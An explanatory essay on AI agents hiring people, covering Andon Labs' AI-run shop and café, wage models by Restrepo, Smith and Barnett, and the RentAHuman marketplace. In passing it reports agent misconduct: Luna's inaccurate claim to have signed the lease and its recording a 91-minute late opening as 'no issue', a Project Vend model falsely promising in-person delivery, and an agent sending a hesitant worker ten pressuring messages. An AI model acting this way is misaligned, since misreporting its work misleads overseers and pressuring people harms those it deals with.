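# What people could sell to AI systems, and whether the demand would last

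## Who the buyer is and what counts as a human edge

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a payment card, have begun to buy services from people. In an early and well-documented case, Andon Labs, a startup that builds and tests such agents, signed a three-year lease on a shopfront in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna the task of opening a shop there. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna found painters on Yelp, sent an enquiry, gave instructions over the phone and paid them after the job. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up the shelves. Andon Labs said Luna hired people because it has no body and "general-purpose robotics isn't quite there yet".

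The painters had something the agent needed and could not supply for itself. As AI systems take over more work, how many sales like this will there be, how much will people earn from them, and will they last once the systems can do nearly everything? The shop also needed someone to sign the lease, which Andon Labs' founders did, and a landlord who would agree to let the premises. Robots may eventually do the painting, but better robots would not have supplied the signature or the landlord's agreement.

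### Four kinds of buyer

The painters dealt with Luna, but the money came from Andon Labs. The buyer's identity affects how much they will pay, what could make them stop buying, and whether anyone can enforce the agreement.

The most ordinary buyer is a firm that uses AI as a tool. It might pay people to check a model's output or to write examples for the model to learn from, and the AI system itself handles no money. Such firms are widespread by late 2026, though many make only limited use of AI. *Blue Language Labs Launches MyOS Business for AI Agents*, a press release in Business News This Week, cites a survey of small firms in a Goldman Sachs support programme, in which 76% reported using AI and 14% said it was fully embedded in their core operations.

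The next kind of buyer is an agent that spends the money of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent may find the seller and agree the terms within limits the principal has set. With the product in that press release, for example, each business owner writes a mandate that lists whom the agent may deal with, what it may commit to, how much it may spend and when a person must approve. The agent cannot widen its own permissions. Buyers of this kind exist but are new. On the marketplace RentAHuman, agents can hire people for physical errands. The press release comes from the product's vendor, and the one customer it describes in detail, a New York restaurant group, is still developing its programmes.

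Luna is an example of another case, a business that AI runs from day to day. It picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired two full-time staff. Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm under a second agent, Mona. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, and the company, not Luna, legally employs the shop's workers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, which is an overstatement. A post in Luna's own name, *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and a "Board" that it consults when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Luna's account of its own work calls for some caution, because it also told NBC News by email that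 its duties included signing the lease.

The shop is also a poor guide to commercial demand, because a research budget pays for it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three years, while Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 to work with. In September the shop had made sales but no profit. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a report by the local news site SFGate, describes a store with no customers and fast losses. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that the Stockholm café was not making money after about five months either. So AI-run businesses exist and hire people, but so far the best-known ones do so at their owner's expense. More may follow, since Ledge.ai's *AIに事業運営を丸ごと任せる* (2026) reported on 30 September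 2026 that Andon Labs had released a research preview of Pion, a platform for handing an entire business to AI agents.

The last kind of buyer, which is hypothetical, is an AI system with property and aims of its own. It would have to hold money that no person could take back and spend it on goals that no principal had set. Luna does not come close, because the shop belongs to a subsidiary that Andon Labs owns outright.

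In every case except the hypothetical one of an AI system that owns its own money, a person or firm ultimately pays for the work. They pay because the service is useful to them, and a worker who goes unpaid can sue them. Whether an AI system with its own money paid would depend on its reasons for paying and on whatever could compel it to.

### Advantage, cost and rent

Four terms from economics are needed to say what a person brings to such a trade.

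Absolute advantage means being able to do a task better, or with fewer inputs, than another producer. A machine that packs 30 boxes an hour has an absolute advantage over a person who packs ten. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same time or resource. If the machine could have handled 60 customer orders in that hour, those orders are the opportunity cost of packing. Comparative advantage means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if worse at it. If the person could handle only two orders in an hour, they have a comparative advantage in packing because they give up fewer orders per box than the machine does. Rent is income from controlling something scarce, rather than pay for work. A landowner whose field lies beside a new railway station can charge more for it without doing any work.

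The same numbers show why a better machine might still leave work for a person. The machine can handle 60 orders or pack 30 boxes in an hour, so it gives up two orders for each box it packs. The person can handle two orders or pack ten boxes, so they give up a fifth of an order for each box. If the person packs for an hour, the ten boxes free up 20 minutes of machine time, in which the machine handles 20 more orders. The person would have handled only two orders in that hour, so output rises by 18 orders. Any payment worth more than two orders and less than 20 leaves both sides better off.

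If the machine then learns to pack 300 boxes an hour while its speed at orders stays the same, ten boxes take it two minutes, the time it needs for two orders, and there is no longer a gain from hiring the person. The person packs as fast as before, but an hour of their work now saves less machine time, and the value of that time is a ceiling on the wage. The ceiling is lower still if the owner can add a second machine for less than the forgone orders are worth. Comparative advantage therefore gives a reason to expect some human work to remain, but no reason to expect it to pay well.

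### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would be left if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He finds three limits on what the machines would take over.

One is the argument just given, which Susskind calls a general equilibrium limit. Leaving people idle wastes labour that could still produce something, so once prices adjust, machines specialise where their comparative advantage lies and people do some of the rest. Susskind gives the example of Lionel Messi, who should leave knitting to others even if he were the world's fastest knitter as well as its best footballer. He acknowledges that having tasks left for people doesn't determine what those tasks pay. In some of his own models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. Wages fare better in other economists' models, depending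 on whether the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people.

Susskind's preference limits come from buyers who want a human to have done the work. They may value the human hand in a work of art, a human achievement, or the knowledge that the listener at a deathbed can feel what they feel. His best case is chess, where machines have outplayed the best humans for decades, yet the game between humans is more popular than ever. His moral limits cover tasks that people think a human ought to perform however well a machine does them, such as passing sentence or deciding to fire a weapon. He notes that tastes can change, and people who give any weight to results will probably drop their moral objection if the machine's results become good enough.

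Demand that rests on preference comes from people, so it raises a different question from the one about Luna's painters. A concert pianist sells to an audience, and the income lasts as long as the audience's taste does, however capable AI becomes. The distinction is blurry, though. An AI-run café might employ a barista partly because customers like to see a person behind the counter, and Luna told USA Today, as quoted by Moneywise, that human intuition in face-to-face service is valuable "for now". The agent does the hiring there, but the customers are the ones who want a human, and that demand would disappear without them.

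Some moral limits on what AI may do give AI-run businesses their own need for human work. If patients or the law insist that a doctor make the final decision, for example, an AI-run clinic has to pay a doctor.

### Why a person's contribution can be scarce

Susskind starts from machines that can already do everything, and he is concerned with work. With less capable systems, and with people who own things as well as work, there are four reasons why an AI system or its operator might have to come to a human:

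1. AI cannot do the task. Luna could not hold a brush. The gap may also be one of practical sense. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and proposed the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode, in an episode that Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes from Andon Labs.
2. AI can do it, but at a higher cost. Susskind's example is the laundry-folding robot, which he says outperforms a person and still loses the work, because a cleaner is far cheaper.
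3. Rules or other people require a human. The lease on Luna's shop is the plain case, and many licences and consents work in a similar way.
4. A human owns the thing needed. The landlord's $7,500 a month depends on no skill that an AI system might learn. It is income from holding a shopfront in a fashionable part of San Francisco.

A service can rest on more than one of these. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Petersson as saying that people helped Luna with the lease and that the agent sometimes struggled with permits. "Struggled" suggests that part of the trouble with permits was ability, which a better model might fix. A better model would not have helped if the law had reserved the task for people.

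None of the four guarantees a good price. San Francisco has many painters, and Luna could call another one, so what a painter can charge depends mostly on what other painters charge and only loosely on what painted walls are worth to the shop. To earn more than the going rate, a person has to be hard for both other people and AI to replace. That is easier for someone who owns the only suitable site or holds one of a fixed number of licences than for someone offering ordinary manual labour.

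### How the demand can end

AI may learn the task, as it would if a general-purpose robot could paint a wall. This removes the first reason on the list but may not remove the second, because early robots could cost more than the painter. Demand then lasts until a substitute costs less than the painter, which might be years later. The substitute could be as simple as prefabricated wall panels.

Redesigning the process can also remove the need for the service. This is easy to overlook because no machine has to match the person. Andon Market, for example, has no cashier. A customer picks up a corded phone and tells Luna what they are buying, and Luna creates the transaction on an iPad with a card reader. But redesign can reduce sales. In Stockholm, Kenh14 reports, Mona stopped ordering fresh pastries and other fresh food to cut waste, which also removed the work of handling it. Customers who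 came in for something to eat left, and sales fell. An owner who wanted a profit would presumably bring the pastries back.

Finally, the rule or the ownership may change. A legislature could let software sign a lease, or a landlord could sell the building to the company that runs the agent. Progress in AI does not directly cause such changes, but it may well increase the pressure for them, because a human signature is a more noticeable delay when the rest of the process is automatic. If demand for a service rests on several of the four reasons, it ends only when none of them holds any longer, unless a redesign removes the need for the service.

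How close AI is to learning these tasks varies widely. Lichtenberg reports that by mid-2026 Andon Labs' agents were advertising jobs, screening applicants, interviewing them by phone and ordering supplies, and that the Stockholm café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. The agents were less reliable at enforcing attendance rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. In July, running on a newer model, it recorded the store opening 91 minutes late as "no issue", according to News Anyway. Petersson guessed in June that AI could already replace the people who run a vending-machine business, and would need perhaps two years for something like Walmart and five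 for health care. These figures deserve caution because he has a business interest in such systems. He expected regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world to hold the agents back, rather than a lack of intelligence.

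## What human work is worth when AI can do all of it

Andon Labs' agents hired people mostly because they could not do the work themselves. Even if AI could do every job at least as well as a person, including painting walls, the owner of a busy machine might still gain by hiring someone slower, as the box-packing example showed. The value of the machine's time would limit the pay. Economists disagree about how high that limit would be and whether it would rise as AI spreads.

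### Smith's doctor

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), an updated repost of an essay from two years earlier, he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. His argument depends on what other work the AI could be doing.

In his example, one gigaflop of compute can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment and produce $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same compute would produce $2,000 if it ran an AI electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200 together.

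This only works if there isn't enough compute for both jobs. Smith calls such a shortage a producer-specific constraint, a limit on AI that does not limit people. Compute qualifies because human brains and muscles do not run on chips, but energy does not qualify because people need it too.

Many readers took the original essay as a promise of good jobs. In the 2026 version, Smith explains that he had claimed only that they were possible if something limits AI without limiting people. He suggests this could be a shortage of compute, or legal limits on the energy and land that data centres use.

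Smith's example shows who should see the patient, but not how much the doctor would earn. Her hour is worth $200 to the patient, so she cannot charge more than that. She also cannot charge more than it would cost to replace her with AI. If an equally good appointment takes a fifth of a gigaflop, and engineering yields $2,000 per gigaflop, replacing her means giving up $400 of engineering, so she keeps the job. Now suppose compute becomes plentiful enough to fill all the engineering jobs, and the best remaining use yields $800 per gigaflop. Replacing her then costs $160, and she has to charge less than that or lose the patient. Her pay therefore depends on the value of the next available use of compute, which may be far below that of the best use.

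### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has worked out what happens to that value, and to wages, as compute grows. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a list of every kind of work in the economy. For each kind, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to the task, and α is the amount of compute that replaces one unit of human labour. If α is 20, then 100 units of compute do the work of five people. The plus sign contains a strong assumption: AI can fully replace a person at any task, given enough compute. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy that controls machines. For work such as therapy, he allows for a high α, on the view that enough extra compute could make up for a missing human touch.

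Some work may not fit that assumption. In *Discussion*, a reply in the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators value. They add that this may not matter much for growth, since output could still expand without limit if AI did enough of the other work. In his slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo argues that even an art form everyone considered infinitely valuable would support growing wages only for a select few.

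The model assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that α becomes finite for every kind of work, and that compute then grows without bound. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

Restrepo then divides work into two types. As output keeps growing, either the amount of bottleneck work must grow too, or the value of an extra unit of it must rise without limit. Producing energy, growing food and advancing science are plausible examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth or causing its price to rise without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

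AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people maintain power stations. As compute grows, everything else can expand, but the supply of maintenance workers cannot. An extra hour of maintenance rises in value until it is worth more than the compute an AI would need to do it. It then makes economic sense to use AI for maintenance. People may still do some of the work alongside the AI, but they no longer limit how much gets done.

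Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, because the principle doesn't require both people and AI to specialise. In the textbook case with two countries and two goods, it predicts only that at least one country will specialise. A very large country may have to make both goods, because its small partner cannot supply enough of either.

In Restrepo's model, people trade with AI systems as a small country trades with a large one. Suppose the large country can always make one more bottle of wine by giving up one loaf of bread. The small country can make 100 bottles or 50 loaves, so it specialises in wine. The large country wants half a million bottles, so it buys the 100 and makes the rest itself. It won't give more than one loaf for a bottle, because it could make the bottle at home for that. The small country gains from the trade, since it ends up with 100 loaves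 instead of 50, but it has no power over the price.

### From compute to wages

People's pay depends on what Restrepo calls their compute-equivalent units (CEU), the compute needed to reproduce the most compute-intensive work they can do. For example, if a plumber can also keep accounts, and an hour of accounts takes 2 units of compute to replace while an hour of plumbing takes 20, the plumber's CEU is 20 and plumbing is the better use of their time. CEU doesn't depend on how difficult people find the work. An accountant may need long and expensive training to do work that saves very little compute.

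Once AI does some of every kind of work, an hour of plumbing has the same effect on the economy as 20 extra units of compute. Human labour and compute can then be added into a single pool, and constant returns make output proportional to its size:

Y = A × (Q + the total CEU of all workers)

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Before AGI, more compute could make each worker more productive, as better tools do. In this formula, more compute makes the pool larger but doesn't change how much each worker contributes.

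In a competitive market people earn what their work adds to output, so wages tend towards A × CEU. Supplementary work that AI has not taken over pays less than that, because otherwise automating it would be profitable. Smith's doctor is in this position at first, since an hour of the doctor's work is worth $200 but would cost $400 to replace. According to Restrepo, so many people can do such work that their wages are too low to justify using compute on it. These jobs may be stable, but their pay cannot keep rising indefinitely.

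Suppose that each unit of compute produces $1 of output per hour. The plumber's ceiling is then $20 an hour, because at $21 the customer would save money by using AI. Now suppose an economy has 2,000 units of compute and 100 workers, each with this ceiling, and AI already does part of every job.

| Compute | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
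| 2,000 units | $4,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 units (tenfold) | $22,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 9.1% |
| 2,000,000 units (thousandfold) | $2,002,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 0.1% |

Nobody's wage has fallen, but all the growth has gone to the owners of compute. As compute keeps growing, labour's share tends to zero.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its *AI chips* dataset that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total compute grew at that rate, the tenfold step in the table would take two and a half years and the thousandfold step seven and a half.

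Better algorithms speed this up. If they halve the compute needed for every kind of work, labour's share falls by the same amount as if compute had doubled. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines hardware, spending and algorithms into one measure, effective compute, and conservatively estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the two steps would take one year and three years respectively.

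If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every job, wages in the model would not fall, because each unit of compute would also produce twice as much. A worker loses when AI improves faster at their job than at others. If the compute needed for plumbing alone fell from 20 units to 10, and plumbing were a small part of the economy, the plumber's wage ceiling would drop to about $10.

Compute may not keep growing this fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, exponential growth is technically feasible until around 2030, but experts disagree about what follows. Thompson and colleagues are more doubtful. They point out that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but 8% a year in 2008–2013, and that most of AI's recent progress came from spending more on compute. There is no clear sign of a stall so far. Epoch AI finds that growth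 in new capacity slowed from about sixfold in 2023, but evidence of further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant.

The table also starts with as much compute as human labour, and the world may be a long way from that. Restrepo puts a human brain's processing power at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. Even the low figure gives about 8 × 10^24 for eight billion people. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the world's stock of AI chips in January. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the stock totals about 1.5 × 10^22, roughly a 500th of the human figure. If AGI had arrived on those chips and needed a brain's worth of compute for each worker it replaced, labour would still have earned nearly all income. But a brain's processing power may be a poor guide to the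 compute a job requires, since AI already does some tasks with far less.

### Whether AI's time becomes ever more valuable

Smith argues that the opportunity cost of using AI for minor tasks will keep rising "without limit", because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. This is Smith's reply to readers who say that compute will become too cheap to matter.

In Restrepo's basic model, the value of one more unit of compute falls or stays level as compute accumulates, and it settles at the constant A. Output in the table grows 500-fold while A remains $1. People with higher incomes want more from AI, but their extra income comes from extra compute, which can meet the added demand. Wages depend on the value of the next unit of compute, not on the total value, which rises without limit. Smith is right that the opportunity cost never falls to zero.

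A forum post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, presents the disagreement as a question of whether supply of AI labour or demand for it would grow faster. Labour keeps its value as the human population grows because people find new things to do, whereas a manufactured product usually gets cheaper as demand grows because factories make more of it. AI labour resembles both. A high price would make it very profitable to build more chips and robots, and a low price would make it very profitable to find new uses for them. The post's rough guess is that the chips and power to run an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at current prices, which would cap human wages for the same work far below what a person could live on. That figure is speculative because nobody knows how much compute an AGI would need.

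Smith's optimism therefore depends on chips staying scarce relative to their uses. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year despite that expense. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level.

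Smith's claim holds in an extension of Restrepo's model for as long as technology keeps improving, although labour's share of income still goes to zero. In this extension, AI does scientific research, which raises a productivity level Z that multiplies all output. Wages become Z × A × CEU, so they grow at the same rate as Z. That rate is the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Output grows at the sum of the growth rates of Z and compute. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, wages grow by 5% a year and output by 15%.

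Technology probably cannot improve forever. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) calculates that productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could still rise for a long time before progress stops, and Barnett thinks this is plausible.

Smith also expects the wealth that AI creates to raise pay. If output per person reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily spend $300 on a haircut. But even rich people would have no reason to pay $300 if an AI gave an equally good haircut for $30, unless they preferred a human barber. Demand for human barbers would then depend on taste.

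### The cost of dealing with a person

Restrepo's wage formula leaves out the time and effort of employing someone. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, points out that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. The employer also has to find the worker, agree on a price, wait for the work and check it.

Suppose the plumber's customer is an AI agent. Finding and instructing the plumber costs the agent $3 of compute per job, and checking the repair costs $4. Other parts of the project stand idle while the plumber works, which costs another $5 an hour. A one-hour job saves $20 of compute, so after these costs the agent can pay at most $8. An eight-hour job saves $160 and the costs come to $47, so the agent can pay up to about $14 an hour. For any job shorter than 28 minutes, the costs exceed the saving,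 and the agent would turn down the plumber's help even if it were free.

The wage for the one-hour job falls to zero when waiting costs $13 an hour instead of $5. This could happen if the rest of the project sped up, so that each idle hour wasted more, even if the plumber got no slower and AI got no better at plumbing. AI might reduce some of the other costs, for example by giving clearer instructions or using cheap sensors to check the pipe, but making the plumber work faster would be harder.

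Mistakes and wasted materials also reduce what human work is worth. The same reply gives the examples of a surgeon with a lower success rate than an AI and a delivery driver who has more accidents. A commenter objects that human work would be much cheaper, because AI would be used for more valuable research. But if an AI driver costs $20 an hour and a human driver causes $25 more damage per hour, the AI is cheaper even if the human works for free.

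People whom AI-run firms won't hire could still work for one another. Restrepo uses this possibility to argue that workers as a group cannot end up worse off than before AI. A representative group of workers, moved to a zone without AGI, could produce as much as they did before. If their combined wages outside the zone were less than the value of that output, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. The argument covers average wages, so particular workers may still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, whereas a real zone would have to compete with AI for fields, buildings and power.

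### When the wage is too low to live on

The work that comparative advantage leaves to people may pay too little to buy food. Barnett considers this the main flaw in the optimistic case, since anyone can find a job if they accept a low enough wage.

The usual warning is that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that food was becoming cheaper, but horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time for care, and both became more valuable in other uses. He worries that if the owners of AI can turn energy into enough profit, they may bid its price so high that people cannot afford fuel or food. As human precedents, he mentions the farms that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and the cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s.

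Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. People and AI are not perfect substitutes, people can use new technology and capital, and people own the AI and will spend some of the gains on things people make. The first reason contradicts the premise that AI can do everything. The second is weaker in Restrepo's model, where more compute no longer makes workers more productive, though better technology does. Ownership is the most important difference, but it helps the owners first. Other people benefit only if the owners choose to buy from them or a government redistributes the income.

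In his own argument, Barnett adds land, which no investment can increase. He uses a standard production function in which output depends on labour, capital and land, each raised to a power, and the powers add up to one. AI counts as extra labour. For example, the powers could be 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow tenfold while land stays fixed, output rises only about eightfold, so the wage falls by 21%. If they grow a thousandfold, the wage halves and the rent on an acre rises about 500-fold.

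Paying for an acre then takes a thousand times as many hours of work as before. Someone who used to spend a tenth of their pay on the land that houses and feeds them would need a hundred times their pay for the same land. In this formula, better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so it helps people afford the land they need only by reducing how much they need, for example through higher crop yields.

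Without AI, this fall in wages has a limit, because starvation eventually shrinks the workforce and wages recover. AI removes that limit, because an AI worker needs only its own energy and upkeep, which may cost less than feeding a person. Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will drop below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100. He does not derive these odds from the production function.

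Thompson and colleagues also worry about scarce resources. They doubt that constant returns would hold for labour and compute alone, since materials such as rare earth minerals might still limit growth. Restrepo responds that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, wages and rents combined would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. But a higher total would not help the many people who own no land and have to pay rent.

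Low wages need not mean poverty if people have another income. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predict that wages will collapse while living standards rise, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and would profit from the automation they describe as good for most people. Smith relies on governments to stop AI from taking the energy that people need. That may be a reasonable expectation, but it no longer depends on comparative advantage.

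All these wage calculations also assume that whoever controls the AI would rather buy from people than take what they have. Thompson and colleagues consider a milder failure, in which AI owners gain so much political power that workers no longer receive what their work is worth.

### Before AI can do everything

Restrepo describes two routes to the AGI economy. On one, AI can do a job long before there is enough compute to make using it worthwhile. People gradually move out of the tasks that AI takes over, and total wages rise throughout. On the other, compute is plentiful, so firms use AI for a job as soon as it can do it, and a worker's wage can fall suddenly. A plumber might earn $80 an hour while plumbing is a bottleneck and AI cannot do it, then drop to the $20 ceiling once AI can.

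On the rough route, high and rising pay for a skill may mean that it is one of the last that AI lacks. Someone choosing a career cannot infer from the pay how long AI will lack it. In Smith's summary of a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages also collapse suddenly when machines take over the last human task, although they do not fall to zero.

Thompson and colleagues give reasons this might take a long time. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that hiring people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating fell by half every year. The cost of running language models has fallen much faster than that, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because installing and maintaining a vision system in a small bakery involves other expenses. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers will gain from now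 on. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but the world is already partly automated, and in the past wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

Newer models mostly concern this intermediate period. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) starts from the fall in labour's share of American income, from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise the average wage. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) explains how both can happen. Labour's share falls once AI and labour are fairly easy to substitute for each other, but wages fall only if substitution is easier still. In the paper's main calibration, 10% more AI capital reduces labour's share by about 1%. Restrepo assumes that AGI is a perfect substitute for labour, which is past the point where both fall, so rising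 wages during partial automation would be weak evidence about what happens once automation is complete.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* suggests that AI's effects could differ widely between jobs. In its most extreme scenario, total output is 32% higher by 2030, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have without it. Anthropic develops AI systems, and Restrepo sits on its Economic Advisory Council. No model has settled the longer-run outcome. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews this literature, including work from 2026, and finds the predictions for output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive".

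## Physical tasks and on-the-spot observation

The plumber in the last example earned $80 an hour as long as AI could not do plumbing. Software agents lack many such skills because they have no body. An agent can order a part and work out how to install it, but someone has to bring it to the building and install it.

Agents also need people to look at things, because their information about a place comes from what people or sensors have recorded. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the example of checking whether a shop address exists. If nobody has recorded the answer, a more intelligent model can only make a better guess, and finding out takes a person who goes there or a camera already in place. Better models alone will therefore do little to end the demand for observation.

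Other tasks, such as attending a meeting or collecting a registered parcel, need someone the people there will deal with. A capable robot might manage these too, unless a law requires a person.

### What people do in AI-run shops

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and could inspect it on request, and according to the model's instructions, they charged by the hour. At one point the model told customers it would deliver products in person. The shop lost money, more because the model sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked than because it couldn't do physical work.

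Luna and Mona, the agents running Andon Labs' later shop and café, needed people on the premises for most of the day, so they hired regular staff. An agent that hires someone for months doesn't have to find and instruct a new person for each task, and regular staff notice things the agent did not think to ask about.

There may be other businesses of this kind. *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, mentions an AI-managed laundromat among the experiments RentAHuman has supported, but gives no results.

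### From request to payment on RentAHuman

RentAHuman's main business is a marketplace that lets an AI agent hire someone for an hour in a place where it has no staff. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) explains that a developer first connects an agent to the site through an interface built for software. The agent can then search profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It either messages one person or posts an open task, which the site calls a bounty, and chooses among the applicants.

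The buyer's money stays in escrow while the worker does the job. The worker then uploads proof, such as a photograph that records the time and place, and the agent checks it and releases the money. A human buyer can do the same without an agent. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, the site adds an 18% fee to the buyer's bill, so a $100 job costs $118. The site's terms make the client responsible for what the agent does and for paying the people it hires.

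Proof requirements can be demanding for workers. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks visible on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 37% required photographs, 31% required evidence of the worker's identity, and 19% required repeated work or checks on separate occasions. An agent that cannot see the job has good reason to ask for such proof, but workers give up time and privacy to provide it, which the advertised price does not show.

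### Many registered workers, little paid work

Most of the large figures about RentAHuman come from the company and count registrations. In its first days, the company claimed 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Becher puts the number of workers at more than 590,000 by March, and JURIST gives 776,000 for July. RentAHuman advertised 787,000 profiles in early December, so the total has barely grown since July. The total is also a poor measure of how much work is done, because signing up is free. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that in the first days only 13% of users had connected the crypto wallet they needed to receive payment.

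Tani told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March. Even if each job went to a different person, fewer than one in 100 registered workers had done one. Liteplo claimed $20,000 of monthly revenue after two weeks, when the site had 500,000 users. If all of that came from an 18% fee, workers were earning about $111,000 a month in total, or 22 cents per user. Their actual earnings were probably lower, since the site also sells workers a $9.99 monthly subscription.

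The number of tasks is also easy to overstate. Becher compares the 590,000 workers with 11,300 active bounties, a ratio of about 50 to one. But Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found only 303, while the homepage displayed 12,049. The homepage figure equalled the number of worker places in those 303 listings, since a single listing may ask for hundreds of people to follow an Instagram account. At the time, 539,000 people were registered, almost 1,800 for every listing.

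Mehta and Deshkumar's totals are inconsistent, but by any of them, people had filled fewer than 3% of the places for workers. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no workers.

People who tried to earn money on the site did badly. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers of Wired advertised himself at $5 an hour and received no offers. He applied for a $10 job to listen to a podcast and post about it, but got no reply. An agent called Adi did offer him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. After two days he had earned nothing. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them followed an Instagram page for a listing and submitted a screenshot, but the buyer never accepted the application or paid.

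Little had improved by October, when *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in El País, called the platform's success "symbolic for now". Four people offering their services told the newspaper that no AI had ever hired them, according to iProfesional's *Cómo funciona la plataforma que alquila personas a la IA*. One had accepted tasks that never paid and had three dollars in his account. Some jobs do pay. Someone earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the buyer was a human artist. In Porto, someone took a €9 job walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes.

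It is hard to tell how many of the buyers are AI agents. In YeckehZaare's sample, 676 of the 779 tasks were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. The labels are unreliable. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings came through the channels meant for software, yet the site labelled all 99 as human. The May figures could therefore miss many agents. But a person can also post through a software channel, and Liteplo told El País that the posters are usually people who run or use AI agents.

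In YeckehZaare's data, agents appear to buy physical work more often than people do, as might be expected. Of the tasks with an agent or bot label, 75% involved physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label. But the agent and bot tasks came from only 20 account names, and many were research fieldwork, so the difference may reflect a few unusual buyers.

### What the surplus of workers does to pay

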